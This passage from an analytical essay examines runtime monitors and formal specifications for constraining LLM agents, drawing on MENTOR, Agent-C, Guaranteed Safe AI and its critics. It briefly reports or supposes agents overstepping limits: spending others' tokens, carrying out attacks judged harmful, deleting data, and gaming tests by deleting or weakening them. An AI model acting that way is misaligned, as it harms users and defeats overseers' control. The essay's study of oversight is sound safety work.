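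If a step keeps failing, RunAgent has a model carry it out without further checks so that the plan can continue. This is acceptable for these problems because they have no effect on the outside world, and a wrong calendar entry is easy to correct. But if the step were a deletion and the failed constraint were a legal hold, the agent should stop.

### How often the translation is wrong

Anand and colleagues use several models to look for translation errors. One model translates the manual into rules. Another generates sequences of tool calls and labels each as allowed or forbidden by the manual. A program applies the rules to these sequences and reports every case where the result differs from the label. The first model then either corrects its rules or gives reasons why the label is wrong. A third model resolves any remaining disagreements.

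This would probably catch the confusion between "at least 24 weeks" and "more than 24 weeks". It is less likely to catch a misreading the models share. If both take "using" to mean "has the file open", they will agree, but the rule will be wrong for a company that meant something broader. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the rules correct.

The researchers also had different models draft the rules and measured how agents performed under each version. The figures are for a Qwen3 agent and count a task only if the agent succeeded in all three attempts.

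| Model that drafted the rules | Operations tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet | 34% | 46% |

In Operations, a weaker translation halved the agent's success. In retail, Claude Sonnet's rules did at least as well as the others. The agent's success measures the rules' accuracy only indirectly, because the agent may never reach a situation where a wrong rule matters, or may fail for other reasons even when the rules are correct.

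He and colleagues had a model draft the rules, then compared them with the policy themselves, clause by clause, which took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks. This produced 98 rules in total. When they audited the results of completed runs, they still found that some rules were wrong and others were missing. A company that reviewed its rules only once, before the agent started work, would have put the same mistakes into use.

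Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can translate English into Agent-C's rules, but their main results depend on rules the researchers wrote. Human experts also make mistakes. Anand and colleagues cite studies in which people trained in temporal logic often misunderstood its formulas.

Test programs can also contain errors. In a simulated hospital registration task from SOP-Bench, the agent had to look up a patient's insurance status and other details and pass the results to a registration tool. The tool ignored what the agent entered and returned the correct answer, and the benchmark's scorer checked only that answer. Anand and colleagues found that 68% of the runs scored as successful for an unguarded Qwen3 contained wrong entries. A company that tested its rules on such a benchmark would learn little about whether the rules caught wrong entries.

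A correct rule can also fail because of a wrong label. In one MANTRA domain, a Qwen3 agent under MENTOR succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labeling. With each of five open-weight models as the labeler, the figure was between 2% and 7%, far below what the agent achieved with no guard. Training a small open-weight model on GPT-4.1's labels raised the figure to 68%. On the retail tasks, the choice of labeler made little difference.

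For the backups, the notes on legal holds would probably be the hardest text to label. A note might read "released 3 March, reinstated 9 March". If the labeler stops at "released", the program will apply a correct rule to an incorrect label and let the agent delete the backup.

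## Whether formal specification carries over to natural-language instructions

Correct labeling is one of six premises behind the argument that engineers' specification methods can work for agents that take instructions in ordinary language.

1. The monitor observes every event that matters before it takes effect.
2. Each formula matches what the person meant.
3. Events get the right labels, such as "personal data" or "irreversible".
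4. The rules cover the harms that matter.
5. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent has a safe alternative.
6. The rules stay right as the task changes.

If all six are true, a program that checks each tool call can keep the agent within its limits and still let it do useful work. Whether they are true depends on the task. A payment interface lets an agent do little besides pay, refund and cancel. An agent handling airline customer service has more tools and follows a written manual. An agent doing open-ended coding has a general shell and a request such as "make the tests run faster".

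*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, makes an ambitious version of the argument. It proposes pairing an AI system with a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

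Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. "Delete nothing under legal hold", as interpreted by a language model, is at level 2. A handwritten formula for a limited property, such as a backup's age, is at level 3. A formula is at level 4 if it relies on a trained model to recognize concepts, as the legal-hold rule does when the records are prose notes. A level 7 specification would include everything people want in every context.

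### What the monitor can observe

A payment call has fields for the amount and the recipient, so a monitor can read both. A shell command may just run a script that the agent wrote twenty calls earlier. That script could delete files, send data to a stranger and schedule another job, and no general method can determine in advance what every program will do. In a browser, the monitor may detect only a button click, while the effect happens on another company's server.

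A monitor doesn't have to predict effects exactly, though. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the 2024 paper, relies on sound overapproximation, meaning the model can be vague as long as it never rules out something that could happen. A monitor on the staging server could assume that any script it can't analyze might delete every backup, and block it. This would protect the backups but also block much of what makes a shell useful. Checking deletions in the operating system would be better, because it handles every deletion, whichever command caused it. However, the operating system can't predict what a click will do on someone else's website.

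A monitor can observe a customer-service agent's tool calls, but the agent also talks to people. For this reason, Anand and colleagues consider MENTOR unsuitable for tasks that require interaction with people. When He and colleagues checked their own rules for gaps, they looked only for rules that govern changes to records and that a monitor could enforce from tool calls. Either system could miss an agent's promise of a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

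### Whether the formula matches what the person meant

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has long argued that many accidents involving software happen because the software follows flawed requirements. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, would still have crashed even if engineers had proved that its software met the requirements.

The same problem gets worse as agents become more capable. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure may stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it. A loose rule may be good enough for an agent that never looks for loopholes, but not for one that upgrades a customer's ticket to make it eligible for cancellation.

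One reply is that other approaches have the same gap between intention and specification, and that a formula at least lets people see what the rule is. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* contrasts this with training a model on a written constitution, where it's unclear how the text affects behavior. An AI system can also look for cases where two possible formulas give different answers. Someone who can't read temporal logic can still decide such a case, for example whether the agent may delete a backup that is exactly 24 weeks old.

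This makes the review easier but doesn't remove the need for it. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully. She directs a British research program that funds tools for this purpose.

A rule such as "pay at most $500, and only to suppliers on this list" leaves little room for misunderstanding. Service manuals often leave some decisions to the employee's discretion, and anyone translating them into a formal specification has to remove that discretion or have a model exercise it. In the coding example, an agent could make the tests run faster by deleting the slow ones. A rule against deleting tests would still let the agent rewrite them to check less.

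### Labels that require judgment

A formula can forbid irreversible actions, but a command alone doesn't show whether its action is irreversible. For example, PocketOS's cloud provider used to let customers undo a deletion only if they had made it through the dashboard. "Personal data" is also hard to label, because a license plate in a log might identify a driver only to someone with the rental records. If a model decides these cases, the rule still depends on the kind of judgment it was supposed to replace.

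But labeling is easier than deciding whether an action is acceptable overall. A company could measure how often the labeling model is wrong on a few hundred old notes about legal holds. It could also treat every backup as held unless the note clearly shows otherwise, so that any mistakes are more likely to be the safer kind.

Even a program that labels events without a model needs accurate inputs. Jason Liu's termination method also assumes that its inputs are accurate, and his main analysis left out the two tasks that challenged this assumption.

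Labeling is easiest for payments, where most of the facts are numbers and account names. A service agent often has to rely on the customer's word, for example that a trip is urgent because of a death in the family. A coding agent needs labels for secrets, production systems and irreversible changes, often in poorly documented software.

### Harms that nobody listed

Even perfectly translated and labeled rules can omit the most important harm, as they would if nobody had heard about the legal holds. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a broader objection from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who argues that safety in an open world can't be proved because the proof would require a perfect measure of one's own uncertainty.

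The essay replies that a specification can define which states the system may enter without describing everything people value. A list of permitted actions works similarly, but permitted actions can still cause harm. A payment to an approved supplier may settle a fake invoice, and a permitted edit to a program may introduce a security flaw.

The essay also concedes that natural language is too open a domain for this approach to produce safe chatbots, and describes it as better suited to problems that science understands well, such as managing power grids and supply chains. A service manual falls between these two cases because it reflects problems the company has already had. In open-ended coding, nobody can list all the ways a change to a program could hurt its users.

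### What happens after a refusal

A rule that only blocks actions can leave an agent with nothing useful to do. This can itself cause harm, for example if the agent won't rebook a stranded passenger and can't reach anyone who will.

The agent's plan can include alternatives for blocked actions. In He and colleagues' system, when an action is blocked, the agent looks for another branch of its verified plan and falls back on its own reasoning if there isn't one. The monitor still blocks forbidden calls, but the agent isn't guaranteed to find a useful call that is allowed.

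The alternative can also be a way to recover, like the simple controller in the Simplex arrangement. A coding agent could save a copy of the project before each risky change and restore it if necessary. Restoring the copy can't undo a release to customers or a message the agent has already sent.

For payments, the safe alternative is usually not to pay, unless missing a deadline would cause harm, such as a lapsed insurance policy. A customer service agent can transfer a customer to an employee if one is available.

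### When the task changes

Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI is likely to create new situations. In their example, a self-driving car's record of a million safe miles may become a poor guide to its future safety if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

A guarantee can have an end date, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. Software can also compare what happens against what the model predicted. The monitor from He et al. does this in a limited way by ending the run if a tool returns a result that the tool's contract rules out.

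These measures can detect changes in the facts, but not in what the principal wants. A user who learns about the legal holds might decide to buy another disk, but the old rules would still let the agent delete twelve backups. Payment rules may stay correct for months, and a service manual's rules until the next edition. But a coding task can change within an hour if the agent finds that the tests are slow because of the database, which it had no permission to change.

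| Premise | Payment interface | Customer-service desk | Open-ended coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events are visible | Yes | For tool calls, but not for conversation | Only for effects inside a controlled environment |
| Formulas match the meaning | Usually | Where the manual leaves no discretion | Only for a few narrow rules |
| Labels are right | Usually | Often depends on the customer's word | Often doubtful |
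| Harms are covered | Mostly, apart from fraud | For known problems | No |
| A safe alternative exists | Unless a deadline passes | If an employee is available | Until the changes leave the controlled environment |
| Rules stay right | Often for months | Until the manual changes | Often not for a whole run |

MENTOR, Soteria and Agent-C got their main results on tasks with a fixed set of tools and a written policy, so their success is weak evidence about open-ended coding.

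### The chance that ten rules all work

Suppose a model translates each rule correctly with probability 0.95 and labels the rule's events correctly with probability 0.98. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probability that one rule works is

0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931

For ten independent rules, the probability that all of them work is

0.931¹⁰ ≈ 0.489

Although each rule works 93% of the time, the chance that all ten work is slightly less than half. Perfect translation would raise that chance only to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. To reach 95%, each rule would have to work about 99.5% of the time.

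The independence assumption is doubtful because the same model would probably translate all ten rules. If it misunderstands what "using" means, it may mistranslate every rule containing that word. If the ten rules always failed together, the chance that all of them work would be 93%. If no two ever failed together, it would be 1 − 10 × 0.069, or 31%. The true figure could be anywhere in between. Shared failures make it more likely that all the rules work, but they also make the other rules less reliable as backups when one fails.

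A translation error also affects every run until someone corrects it, whereas each new label is another chance to make a mistake. If each label has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance of labeling all sixteen old backups correctly for legal holds is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. Mislabeling any of the thirteen backups that aren't under a hold would only block a deletion. Mislabeling one of the three held backups could let the agent delete it, and the chance of labeling all three correctly is about 94%.

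A second labeling model could reduce the risk if the harness allowed a deletion only when both models found no hold. If their errors were independent, both would miss a given hold with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But two language models trained on similar text are likely to misread some of the same notes, so the actual probability could be as high as 2%.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model will also meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This lower bound is about 63% for the backup agent's 46 calls if ε is 1%. The actual chance of success may be higher because some errors in the model don't affect the result.

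### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

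Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software testing tool, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people work directly on what could go wrong and why, though he still wants formal verification to be one of several approaches.

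The two sides disagree about how detailed the model has to be. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a safety check only has to show that the virus can't enter human cells, even if this means rejecting some useful gene therapies. This answers the demand for precision well, but it covers only one way genetic material could cause harm, and Dickson points out that there are others.

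Dickson's objection is weaker for some agent tasks than for a Mars landing. A bank balance is an entry in a ledger, so a rule about the entry is also a rule about the money. But a legal-hold record only represents a duty to a court, and it may be out of date. The objection is strongest when the result depends on how people respond. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling this by having the model allow for a range of possible behavior and the verifier check all of it, but that range would be very wide for a customer who might say anything.

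Dalrymple designed the Safeguarded AI program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to put these ideas into practice. It aimed in part to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he canceled plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because he expected ordinary frontier models to soon have many of the necessary skills. Ammann reports that £18 million went to tools for modeling and verification instead. She adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the program now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

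The new focus suits formal methods better. ARIA gives a verified firewall as a possible demonstration. An AI system can write the firewall and a proof that it meets a fixed specification, and a small trusted program can check the proof before anyone uses the firewall. Nobody has to prove anything about how the AI system behaves while it works. However, this doesn't help a user who wants an agent to act directly on the staging server.

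In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple says he still considers the original approach technically feasible where people can reliably audit the definition of a hazard. But he no longer expects companies and governments to coordinate on it, and he thinks it would have needed to be ready by now. His rough guess is that 5–12% of GDP comes from tasks for which someone could write a specification with a single correct solution. Even the top of that range leaves out most paid work. The backup clean-up would have a single correct solution, one set of twelve deletions, only after someone had defined "old", identified the protected backups and decided what to do if the goal could not be met.

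### Rules and trained judgment

Some developers rely more on trained judgment than on written rules, because rules can't cover every case. Anthropic's constitution for Claude generally favors judgment for this reason, and because following a rule rigidly can defeat its purpose. It also acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder for a manipulator to get around, so it keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be especially serious.

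The PocketOS deletion shows why judgment is needed. A program that enforced the exact wording of the agent's rule about git commands would have allowed the deletion.

Dalrymple himself now puts more weight on judgment. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he argues for training AI systems to be wise and says he believes some recent models have become wiser. His evidence comes largely from his own conversations with them, and the show notes quote him as saying he can't transfer it to others. This evidence therefore gives other people little reason to rely on a model's judgment about their files.

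Judgment has also failed in cases where a simple rule would have worked. If a program had limited OpenAI's research model to accounts OpenAI had supplied, the model couldn't have spent someone else's test tokens, whatever it concluded about the ethics. Mythos 5 often judged correctly that an attack would harm a real person but carried it out anyway, so better judgment alone may not be enough.

A developer can combine the two by letting the agent refuse actions that the monitor allows, but not take actions that the monitor forbids. For the backups, a program could enforce the age limit, the list of legal holds and the cap on deletions. The agent could still leave an eligible backup alone if it found a note suggesting that someone needed it. If a rule wrongly blocks a harmless deletion, it stays in force until someone with authority changes it, and the server stays fuller in the meantime.
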